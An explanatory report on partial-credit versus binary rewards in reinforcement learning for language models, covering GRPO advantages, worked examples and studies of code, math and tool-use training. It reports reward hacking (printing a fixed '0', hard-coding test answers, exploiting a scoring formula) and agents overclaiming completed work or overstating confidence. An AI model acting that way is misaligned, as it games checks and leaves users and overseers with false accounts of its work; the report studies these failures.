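# Partial Credit in AI Training Rewards: Effects on Success and on Self-Assessment

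## What partial credit is and how a reward changes a model

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more frequent. Partial credit is any reward above the minimum for an output that does not fully accomplish the task. The usual alternative is a binary reward, which is 1 for full success and 0 for everything else.

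Suppose a user asks a model for a function that merges overlapping bookings in a calendar list, and the model writes one that returns the list unchanged. The task comes with ten unit tests, short automatic checks that run the function on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Eight of the tests happen to use lists without overlaps, so the function passes them even though it is useless to the user. A binary reward for this function is 0, while a reward equal to the pass rate, the share of tests passed, is 0.8.

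Neither number is obviously right. The function runs and returns the right kind of object, and a model that cannot yet do that arguably has something to learn from it. But the function does none of the merging that the user asked for. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect rewards, reduces the choice to whether an output that meets one of two constraints should earn 0.5 or nothing. Real cases look much like the invented function. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, show a program for filling each cell of a matrix with the product of the other cells. It used brute force, passed 84% of the tests and then timed out.

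### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that its parameters determine, so repeated runs on the same prompt usually give different outputs. Researchers therefore call the model in training a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy has no reference answer to copy, so training can only make the outputs it has produced more or less likely.

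The training algorithm needs to know what counts as a good score for each prompt. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, that a reward of 0.7 could be excellent on a very hard question or poor on an easy one. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score. The common method today, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. An output's advantage is its reward minus that average.

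Suppose the model writes four programs for one prompt and only the first passes every test. The binary rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The first program has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each of the others has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm then works out, for each program, which small change to the parameters would make that program more likely, multiplies the change by the program's advantage, and adds up the results:

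```
parameter change = step size × sum over outputs of
                   (advantage × direction that makes the output likelier)
```

This policy-gradient update raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. GRPO also clips the update, typically once a token's probability has changed by about 20%, so that one unrepresentative batch doesn't damage the model. The updated model then writes the next batch, and the process repeats.

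*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this gives about +1.73 and −0.58. Some later versions, including the one in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), omit the division. Dividing changes the size of the push but not its sign, so this section uses the plain differences.

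Now suppose the second of the four programs is the one that returns the bookings unchanged, and the other two failing programs pass three tests each.

| Program | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges overlaps correctly | 10 of 10 | 1 | +0.75 | 1.0 | +0.40 |
| Returns the list unchanged | 8 of 10 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.8 | +0.20 |
| Faulty attempt | 3 of 10 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
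| Another faulty attempt | 3 of 10 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.3 | −0.30 |

With the pass rate as the reward, the update makes the useless program more common instead of rarer, as it did under the binary reward. Most of the dispute over partial credit is about whether this reversal does good or harm.

The sign of the advantage depends on the other programs in the group, though. If the other three had all succeeded, the mean would be 0.95, and the same 0.8 would have an advantage of −0.15. Partial credit therefore reinforces only the partly right attempts that beat the model's current average, and as the model improves, failures that were once above average are suppressed. This is a reason for optimism about partial credit, but it requires the average to rise, and full successes can raise it only once they appear in the samples. In a group with pass rates of 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the do-nothing function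 gets the only positive advantage (+0.40), whereas a binary reward would give four zeros and no update.

When a model receives a reward only at the end of its output, GRPO gives every token in that output the same advantage. If the model ends its answer with a claim such as "this handles all cases", the update makes that claim more or less likely along with the code above it, whether or not the claim is true.

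### Where the intermediate numbers come from

Designers have found several ways to put a number on a partly right attempt.

- Pass rate. A program that passes 8 of 10 tests earns 0.8. *RefineRL* (2026), on competitive programming, counts only the tests passed before the first failure and squares the fraction, so a program that fails at the ninth test earns 0.64.
- Staged credit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program rising scores for valid syntax, for running without a crash and for producing output, and reserves full credit for passing tests.
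- Similarity to a reference answer. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, score a bug fix from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matches the fix that the human developers adopted, and give −1 to anything in the wrong format.
- Credit per reasoning step. A process reward model, a separate model that scores the individual steps of a solution, can reward four sound steps of algebra even when the fifth goes wrong.
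- Rubric points. A rubric is a weighted checklist of criteria by which a judge model scores an answer. With one point for the right final answer and one for supporting reasoning, a well-argued wrong answer earns half.

The lowest reward can be negative. *CodeRL* (2022), an early example of staged credit, gave −1 to a program that does not compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that fails a test and +1 to one that passes every test. The −0.3 is still partial credit, because it is higher than −1 and the update depends only on differences between rewards. The CodeRL team compared each sampled program with the model's most predictable attempt, and wanted the model to explore imperfect programs as long as they scored higher than that attempt.

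These schemes measure different things. A pass rate reaches its maximum when the program passes every test, but text similarity can score a correct fix that looks unlike the developer's below a near-copy that leaves the bug in. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that lexical similarity (overlap in wording) gave unreliable guidance when it fell below 0.5, and that a model's judgment of similarity in meaning trained better code repair. The standard formula for rubrics, set out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds the products. This makes points interchangeable, so in the two-point rubric above, a wrong answer with good reasoning and a right answer with no reasoning both get half credit.

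Credit per step also lets training treat parts of the same solution differently. In DeepSeekMath's version, each token's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. Training can therefore reinforce a good opening even when the ending is wrong, provided the step scores are accurate.

### Reward hacking

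Each of these rewards is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes hard for it. The standard example is a program that learned to circle for points in a boat-racing game and never finished the race.

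*Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to write code in less common programming languages, tried giving a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without error but gave the wrong output, with the full reward still at 1. The model, Qwen 3 4B, began to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Advantages explain how such a small reward could have this effect. If the other three programs in a group crash and score 0, the program that prints "0" has an advantage of +0.15, the only positive one in the group. Printing "0" is also far easier to learn than solving the problem, and during training the average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward.

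Models can hack a binary reward too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists among its examples models that hard-code answers to pass unit tests, and such a program can earn the full reward of 1. With partial credit, an output can earn some reward without passing every test.

Some of the harm that critics attribute to partial credit comes from a model settling on a mediocre strategy, not from hacking. For example, a model that tries to merge bookings as intended might keep passing eight tests out of ten and stop improving because it already earns partial credit. The two problems need different remedies, since a better test suite may stop hacking but do little for a model that has stopped improving.

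### Measuring whether a model "feels competent"

People sometimes worry that partial credit makes a model feel competent while it is failing. In this report, "feeling competent" refers to the model's self-assessment, which is either a confidence figure it states or a claim that it has completed the work. Both can be checked against the facts, and neither implies anything about inner experience.

Stated confidence is the easier of the two to score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each and gets four right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 50 percentage points.

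Researchers mostly report three measures. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a study of training models to state honest confidence, uses all three. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the example, all ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.50. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.49. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

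The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The measures can give sharply conflicting results. Here are the same ten answers, four right and six wrong, under four patterns of stated confidence. Each confidence level has its own bin.

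| Stated confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 40% on everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on right answers, 80% on wrong | +0.44 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| 90% on right answers, 10% on wrong | +0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about the case in the second row, where a model always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its ECE is perfect, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad. The third row shows the reverse. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the confidence figures, so a model can inflate them all by the same amount without changing its AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes. The first column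 of numbers measures inflated self-assessment most directly, because ECE has no sign and also counts underconfidence as an error.

The gap between estimated and actual success can be as wide on real tasks as in the invented example. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of early 2026 attempt 100 software tasks, then asked each model, in a fresh session, to inspect each of its finished patches and estimate the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77% against a true success rate of 22%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's was 73% against 35%. AUROC for these reviews ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, so the estimates barely separated working patches from broken ones.

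Claims of completion need a different test because they are not numerical. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define overclaiming as reporting work that the model's own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition does not depend on the model's intent or on whether the task succeeded. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and logged which files each one opened. In 67.9% of runs the model skipped at least one file, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review.

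A claim of completion can also be mistaken in a looser way, when the agent did the work but did not achieve what the user wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", although the delivery was unfinished because the pull request the user cared about was following a different branch.

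### Two claims that need separate evidence

The worry about partial credit combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that partial credit reinforces unsuccessful strategies, so that the model fails more often in ways that earn substantial partial credit. The second is that it leads the model to overstate its own success.

In the bookings example, suppose that training on pass rates has made the do-nothing function the model's habitual answer. Each time, the model writes that the function passes eight tests, leaves overlapping bookings unmerged, and has a 2% chance of being what the user needs. Its strategy is unsuccessful, but its self-assessment is excellent. Failure and candour also occur together in practice. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which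 agents admitted partial completion or failure. In all nine unsupported reports, the agents claimed completion.

A model trained without partial credit can still be overconfident. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a binary reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model would get these scores if it stated roughly 100% confidence on every question and was wrong 37% of the time. Under a binary reward, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

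Because of that result, finding that a model trained with partial credit is overconfident is weak evidence for the second claim. The same model trained with a binary reward might be just as overconfident, or more so. A more informative experiment would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, change only the reward, and compare each copy's stated success with its actual success. Researchers have run comparisons of this kind for the first claim, counting full successes under each reward, but the evidence for the second is mostly indirect.

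## The case for grading attempts by how far they got

The best argument for partial credit comes from tasks that a model almost never completes. If every attempt in a group fails, a binary reward gives each one 0, so the group's average and every advantage are also 0, and the update doesn't change the model. The model then writes its next batch of programs with the same low chance of success, and on a hard enough task this can repeat indefinitely.

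Suppose four programs written for one prompt pass 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the tests. Their average pass rate is 0.375.

| Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.375 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.125 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.375 |

When the reward is the pass rate, training can favor some failed programs over others, and it most strongly reinforces the one that passes the most tests. If that program has the right algorithm but mishandles one kind of input, later batches will contain more programs that need only one fix, and eventually one may pass every test. If it instead resembles the function that returned the bookings unchanged, and passes 75% of the tests only because they are easy, the model will write more programs like that. The advantages are the same in both cases, so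 the same update creates both the promise and the risk of partial credit.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, makes this push larger. The four advantages become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Under a binary reward, a single full success among four programs gets +1.73, so the push for the best of four failures is about three quarters as large. Pass rates of 0%, 1%, 2% and 3% would produce the same four advantages.

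### How often a whole group fails

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give a formula for how often a binary reward provides no signal. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability q, the group is uninformative when all of them succeed or all of them fail:

```
chance of no signal = q^G + (1 − q)^G
```

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem, the chance that all eight fail is 43% when its success rate is 10%, 66% when it is 5%, and 92% when it is 1%.

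An agent that fixes software may take dozens of turns, and a single reward at the end also gives little information about which turn went wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem, gives the example of one bad tool call at turn 3, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty. A pass rate doesn't solve this, because it is also one number for the whole attempt, but it does at least separate attempts that got further from those that got nowhere.

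Even a pass-rate reward can be too sparse. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. After 146 steps the training was stable, but the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. By the formula above, about two thirds of groups of eight would contain only zeros even under a pass-rate reward, if all attempts were equally likely to pass a test.

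Designers give partial credit for milestones short of full success. *SecureCodeRL* gives a reward of 0.6 to any program that runs and prints something, because about a quarter of the failures in its benchmark printed nothing. Its results are only weak evidence that this works. On 20 prompts per model, the best model passed at least one test on one prompt, and the others passed no tests. The pilot also had no matching run with a binary reward.

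### Starting with partial credit and then withdrawing it

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration that partial credit can get a model past the stage where all its attempts fail. The team built DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have already seen solutions in it.

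In one family of puzzles, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 of them with three reward schedules.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | The pass rate levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
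| Pass rate first, then binary | Full success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100% |

Neither reward was enough alone. Training on the pass rate enabled the model to write a complete solution occasionally, and training on the binary reward then made it do so reliably. Each training step used 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.01%, that would give one complete solution about every 13 steps, which helps explain the long flat period after the switch.

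The switch probably helps because the pass-rate reward updates the model even when a group contains no solution. Almost every group is like that at first, and each one reinforces whichever failure scores best. Under the binary reward, those groups have no effect, so only complete solutions change the model. This experiment is therefore strong evidence for partial credit as a temporary aid, but it also shows a model stalling when partial credit is kept.

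A short warm-up with pass-rate reward can help when success is rare but possible. On another family of Manufactoria puzzles, which were occasionally solvable for the model, the model improved faster and more steadily with 100 steps of pass-rate reward followed by binary reward than with binary reward from the start. The warm-up failed on a harder family, where the pass rate rose a little and levelled off but the model never produced a full solution.

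### Credit for the sound part of a wrong solution

A mathematical solution has no unit tests to count. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a judge model instead, which reads a solution divided into steps and estimates where the first error is. Its progress score is the expected share of steps before that error. In the version that also uses an answer key, the reward is:

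```
reward = 1                 if the final answer is correct
         0.5 × progress    if it is wrong
```

If the judge assigns 100% probability to the first error being in step 7 of 10, the progress score is 0.6 and the reward is 0.3. If it assigns 50% each to step 3 and step 7, the expected progress is 0.4 and the reward is 0.2. A wrong solution cannot earn more than 0.5.

To check whether the judge was finding real errors, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the model restart 800 of its failed solutions. The model reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before the flagged step, but only 6.9% of the time when that step was kept. For steps chosen at random, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%, so the judge's choice of step clearly mattered.

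The training experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and 1,758 competition problems, each of which the model solved in at most three of eight attempts. After 50 steps, Agnihotri and Kapoor tested each trained model on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems.

| Reward during training | MATH500 | Hardest MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Answer key alone | 75.3% | 50.6% |
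| Answer key plus step credit | 75.7% | 52.1% |
| Judge alone, no answer key | 74.1% | 48.9% |

In the run that added step credit to the answer key, all eight answers were wrong in 42–51% of groups. With the answer key alone, the model would have learned nothing from those groups. Yet the run with step credit scored only 0.4 points higher on MATH500 than the run without it, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to +2.1, so it is unclear whether step credit helped at all. Each reward had only one training run, and scoring the same saved model twice elsewhere in the project gave results about one point apart.

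Halfway through the same runs, the model trained with step credit scored 71.9%, slightly below the original model, while the one trained on the answer key alone had reached 75.0%. That model also did slightly better on the training problems by the end (23.0% against 21.6%). Step credit made each training step take about twice as long.

The experiment's conditions were also milder than those in the all-fail argument. The original model had solved 935 of the 1,758 problems at least once in eight attempts, so a binary reward already had something to reinforce. Both researchers work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. The judge has about 27 billion parameters and the trained model has 1.7 billion, so any benefit may come partly from a strong model teaching a weak one.

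Grading was less reliable in the run without an answer key, where the judge's estimated probability that the final answer was right replaced the key. The estimates averaged 28%, but only 17% of answers were right. Wrong answers earned 0.41 on average and right answers 0.73, while the answer key gives 0 and 1, a much wider gap.

### Agents that build models and repair software

An agent can fail at many points before it produces a result that can be scored. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs for Kaggle competitions, in which entrants build predictive models from a dataset. A program that can't load the data and one that saves its predictions in the wrong folder both fail to produce a valid entry, although the second is nearly finished.

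The team's rewards had three levels:

- A program that failed completely received −10.
- A program that got further before failing received an extra 0.1 for each progress marker it printed. The markers covered importing libraries, loading data, building a model, training it and running it on the test data.
- A program that produced a valid entry received its actual competition score, usually between −1 and 1.

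With five markers, an unfinished program earns about −9.5. Partial credit therefore ranks the failures but keeps them all far below a typical working program. With a pass rate, by contrast, a failing program can earn 0.9 and a working one earns 1.

A separate, frozen copy of the original model, not the agent, inserted the markers into the agent's code as print statements. If the agent had controlled them, training would have rewarded it for printing "loaded data" without loading any. Using a separate copy removes this easy form of reward hacking, though a printed marker still shows only that the program reached a certain line.

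The trained 3-billion-parameter model got the best score on 8 of 12 competitions against several larger models that the agents used without further training. On average, it scored 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024. These results reflect the whole training method, which also gave more weight to programs that took longer to run. Yang and colleagues also ran a test that removed only the partial credit. On the three competitions they plotted, average scores rose faster with partial credit. Without it, training runs more often failed to produce any valid entry.

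The researchers chose the 12 competitions because the original model could produce at least one valid entry in 128 tries. The results therefore support partial credit where success is rare, but don't show whether it helps on tasks where success never occurs. Rewarding only the final score also had a problem. On a task about finding emotional phrases in tweets, the agent settled on a program that searched the test text using the competition's scoring formula, without training a model.

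Mehta and colleagues have since used partial credit on a far larger scale, training Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 software tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that the agent's work passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25. On tasks that changed an existing codebase, the reward dropped to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before, so it couldn't earn credit for new features while breaking old ones.

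The trained model improved on all six benchmarks the team tried. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it went from 67.4% to 82.0%. Many of the original model's failures had been near misses. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add new features to existing projects, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Partial credit is well suited to failures like these, since there was often little left to fix. But Mehta and colleagues did not train a second copy with a binary reward, so it's unclear from their results how much of the gain came from partial credit. The three researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

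### Fine and coarse rewards for using tools

A more direct comparison comes from tool use, where a model must choose a function and supply the right inputs. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gave separate credit for the tool's name, the names of its inputs and their values. Suppose a model should request the weather for a city and a date, and gets everything right except the date. It earns three of four matching points, which converts to +1.5 on a scale from −3 to +3. Under the coarsest version of the reward, any mistake in the call gives −3.

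Both versions gave up to one extra point for correct formatting, so even the coarse reward included a little partial credit. Qian and colleagues kept the rest of the training the same and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Model | Separate credit for each part | Exact match only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 36.0% |

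Finer credit gave better results each time, but it helped with different skills. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, much of the difference was in recognizing that none of the available tools was relevant, which the model did 56.4% of the time after fine-grained training and 12.2% after coarse training. It had done so 82.5% of the time before either training, so both rewards damaged this ability, the finer one less. With Llama-3.2-3B, the two trained versions recognized irrelevant tools about equally well, but the one trained with the finer reward was better at writing tool calls.

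The hardest part of the benchmark, conversations that need tool calls over several turns, offers little support for detailed credit. No version exceeded 6% there, and Qwen2.5-3B did better with the coarse reward (5.6% against 3.8%). The overall results suggest that detailed credit helps a small model learn the parts of a tool call, but they don't show that it enables the model to do tasks it could never do before.

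Researchers have not settled on one approach. *MATCH* (2026), a later paper on tool learning, contrasts ToolRL with Tool-N1, which uses a binary reward, and Tool-Zero, which changes how strictly it grades during training. The speed of the change may matter. When Qian and colleagues shifted weight from formatting to correctness during training, a sudden shift after 30 steps lowered overall accuracy for all three models, while a gradual shift raised it for the two 3-billion-parameter models. The abrupt switch in DELTA worked well, but it replaced one measure of correctness with a stricter one.

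### The conditions this view needs

The case for partial credit depends on three conditions. The first is that the model almost never fully succeeds at the start, because otherwise a binary reward already gives it something to learn from. In another DELTA experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the original model sometimes succeeded. Training with binary reward alone raised its success rate on the training problems to about 70%, after a sudden jump near step 200.

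Changes that raise the partial score must also make a complete solution more likely. A program that passes more tests may be closer to working, or it may only handle more of the easy cases. Controlled comparisons of pass-rate and binary rewards can show which is more common. The score must vary between attempts too, or there will again be no difference to learn from.

Some rewards that look like partial credit fail this last requirement. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a map with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never solved it. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two methods that score each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of eventually succeeding. The methods estimate that chance by completing the solution several times from before and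 after the step. Since every completion failed, every step scored zero, and the model had no more to learn from than it did with a binary reward.

When a stronger model completed the solutions, about half of the steps received non-zero scores. The model being trained still learned nothing useful, and its answers often collapsed into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models were too different. A step that helps a capable solver finish may be no use to a model that can't carry out the rest.

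Adding easier maps, with five branches of five points, worked without changing the binary reward. The model learned to solve those maps and then the original task. Maps that were too easy didn't help. After training on maps with two branches, for example, the model often explored only two branches of the large map before giving an answer. Including maps of every size avoided the need to guess the right difficulty.

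Training on easier tasks first is a serious alternative to partial credit, because it removes the all-fail problem without rewarding failed attempts. But the easier tasks must be suitable, and difficulty alone doesn't determine which ones are. Sun and colleagues tried replacing the pass-rate warm-up with practice on related puzzles. One family led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, while another of about the same difficulty produced no progress. Like the target puzzles, the successful family involved finding patterns in the tape, whereas the other involved treating the colours as digits of a number. A pass-rate warm-up doesn't need related puzzles, but it does need tests that some of the model's failed programs can pass.

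## The case for paying only for complete success

When Sun and colleagues rewarded a model for its pass rate on the Manufactoria puzzles, it stopped improving while almost none of its programs were fully correct. Supporters of binary rewards see this as a predictable effect of partial credit. Training strengthens behavior that is already frequent and earns an above-average reward, and on a hard task, half-right answers can be many times more common than right ones.

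### How a common answer outgrows a better one

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shuning Shang and colleagues at Princeton University put this argument into mathematical form. Their simplified policy gives every possible output a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so that outputs with higher scores are more likely. Each update then moves an output's score by an amount that depends on two things:

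```
push on an output's score = its probability × its advantage
```

Probability matters because an answer that the model writes thirty times as often as another gets thirty times as many chances to be reinforced.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs for a prompt: a full success, a partial success that earns 0.5, and a failure. At the start of training, it succeeds fully 1% of the time and partially 30% of the time. With partial credit, its average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.16. With a binary reward, it is 0.01.

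| Output | Probability | Advantage with partial credit | Push | Advantage with binary reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 0.01 | +0.84 | +0.0084 | +0.99 | +0.0099 |
| Partial success | 0.30 | +0.34 | +0.102 | −0.01 | −0.003 |
| Failure | 0.69 | −0.16 | −0.110 | −0.01 | −0.007 |

With partial credit, full success has by far the largest advantage, but partial success is thirty times as common, so training reinforces it about twelve times as much in total. With the binary reward, training slightly discourages partial success and reinforces only full success.

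Probabilities have to add up to 1, so an output can have a positive push and still become less likely. What counts is whether its push is above the average push, weighted by probability:

```
change in probability = probability × (push − average push)
```

At the start, the average push with partial credit is about −0.045, because failures are common and their scores are falling. Full and partial success therefore both become more likely. Later in training, the model might succeed fully 1% of the time, succeed partially 90% of the time and fail 9% of the time, for an average reward of 0.46.

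| Output | Probability | Advantage | Push | Push minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 0.01 | +0.54 | +0.0054 | −0.023 |
| Partial success | 0.90 | +0.04 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| Failure | 0.09 | −0.46 | −0.041 | −0.070 |

Full success still has the highest advantage, but its probability is falling because partial success is so common that even a tiny advantage reinforces it more. If the model trains from the first state under these equations, the probability of full success peaks at about 1.1% and drops to about 0.8% by the time partial success reaches 90%.

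Training then slows down. When nearly every output earns 0.5, the average reward is also close to 0.5, so the usual output has an advantage close to zero. A group of identical half-right answers gives the model as little to learn from as a group of identical failures. In this simplified setting, full success eventually becomes the most common output, but it starts from a probability below its earlier peak, and the training update that reinforces it is proportional to that probability.

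Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, widens the gap between the two reward schemes. A reward that is almost always 0 has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it amplifies a rare 1. In the starting state, this raises the push on full success to about 0.10 with the binary reward but only 0.034 with partial credit, assuming a group large enough to reflect the true probabilities.

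Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, found something similar in experiments on reward hacking. It gave models instruction-following tasks with a hidden extra reward for using certain keywords. The frequency of the rewarded behaviour before training often predicted whether training would amplify it. This supports the role of probability in the formula, although the hidden reward was for an unrelated behaviour rather than a partly correct answer.

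### How long the delay can last

The main theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* concerns a prompt with one best output, one mediocre output and any number of bad ones. The mediocre output's reward lies between the policy's initial average reward and the maximum. Shang and colleagues compare how long two training runs from the same starting point take to bring the average true reward close to the maximum. The mediocre output earns its usual reward in one run and the minimum in the other, as it would under a binary reward.

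For any length of time T, the run with the middling reward finishes at least T later than the other if the best output is rare enough at the start (Theorem 1). The result also holds when the mediocre output is worthless and the designer rewarded it by mistake, which is the usual worry about partial credit.

The theorem depends on four simplifications:

- There is only one prompt, so practice on one task can't help or hurt another.
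- The policy is a linear softmax policy, in which an output's score is a weighted sum of its features. A neural network is far more complicated.
- The gradients are exact. Each update takes account of every possible output in proportion to its probability, including outputs that a real training run would probably never sample.
- The outputs have unrelated features, so raising the score of one leaves the scores of the others unchanged.

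The formal proof also assumes that the policy starts out producing mostly partial successes. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, it requires a starting probability between 2.5% and 5% for failure and below one in 100,000 for full success, which leaves at least 95% for partial success. The worked example is outside this range, but Shang and colleagues also ran small simulations in which the best output started at 5%, 10% or 15% and the mediocre one at 50%. The policy still went to the mediocre output first, and it stayed there longer when the best output was rarer. Simulations with sampled outputs instead of exact gradients showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't confined to the conditions of the proof.

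The proof assumes exact gradients, which helps the binary reward. If full success had a probability of one in 100,000, only about one in a thousand groups of 96 sampled outputs would contain a success, and the rest would produce no update. The proof therefore favours the binary reward in a case where that reward would hardly train the model in practice.

"Arbitrarily large" also refers to a difference in time, and both times grow without limit as the initial probability of the best output, p, shrinks. The proof shows that the slow run takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while the fast run takes at most another constant times p^(−1). If the best output became a million times rarer, the guaranteed ratio between the two times would grow less than threefold. The true ratio could be much larger, since these are only bounds, but the theorem doesn't show that partial credit typically makes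 training many times slower.

### When a partial solution resembles a full one

The easiest assumption to doubt is that the features are unrelated. A program that merges overlapping bookings correctly unless two start at the same minute shares nearly all its code with a correct program. An update that makes it more likely should therefore make most of the correct program more likely too. The function that returns the list unchanged has much less in common with the correct program.

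In the simplified policy, an update to one output's score also changes another's in proportion to the similarity of their features. Suppose the full and partial successes in the worked example have a similarity of 0.5. With partial credit, the score of the full success initially rises by 0.0084 + 0.5 × 0.102 = 0.059, seven times as much as it would without this effect. With a binary reward, it rises by only 0.0099 − 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.008. If the similarity is −0.5, partial credit lowers the score of the full success by 0.043.

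Shang and colleagues prove that with negative similarity, the policy can stall for even longer, and from some starting points it never learns to prefer the best output, even though some parameters would make it do so. They also prove that with strong positive similarity, the mediocre reward no longer causes this kind of delay. If the similarity is high enough, partial credit can even be necessary, because giving the common partial solution a low reward also makes the full solution that resembles it less likely, and the policy never reaches near-perfect performance.

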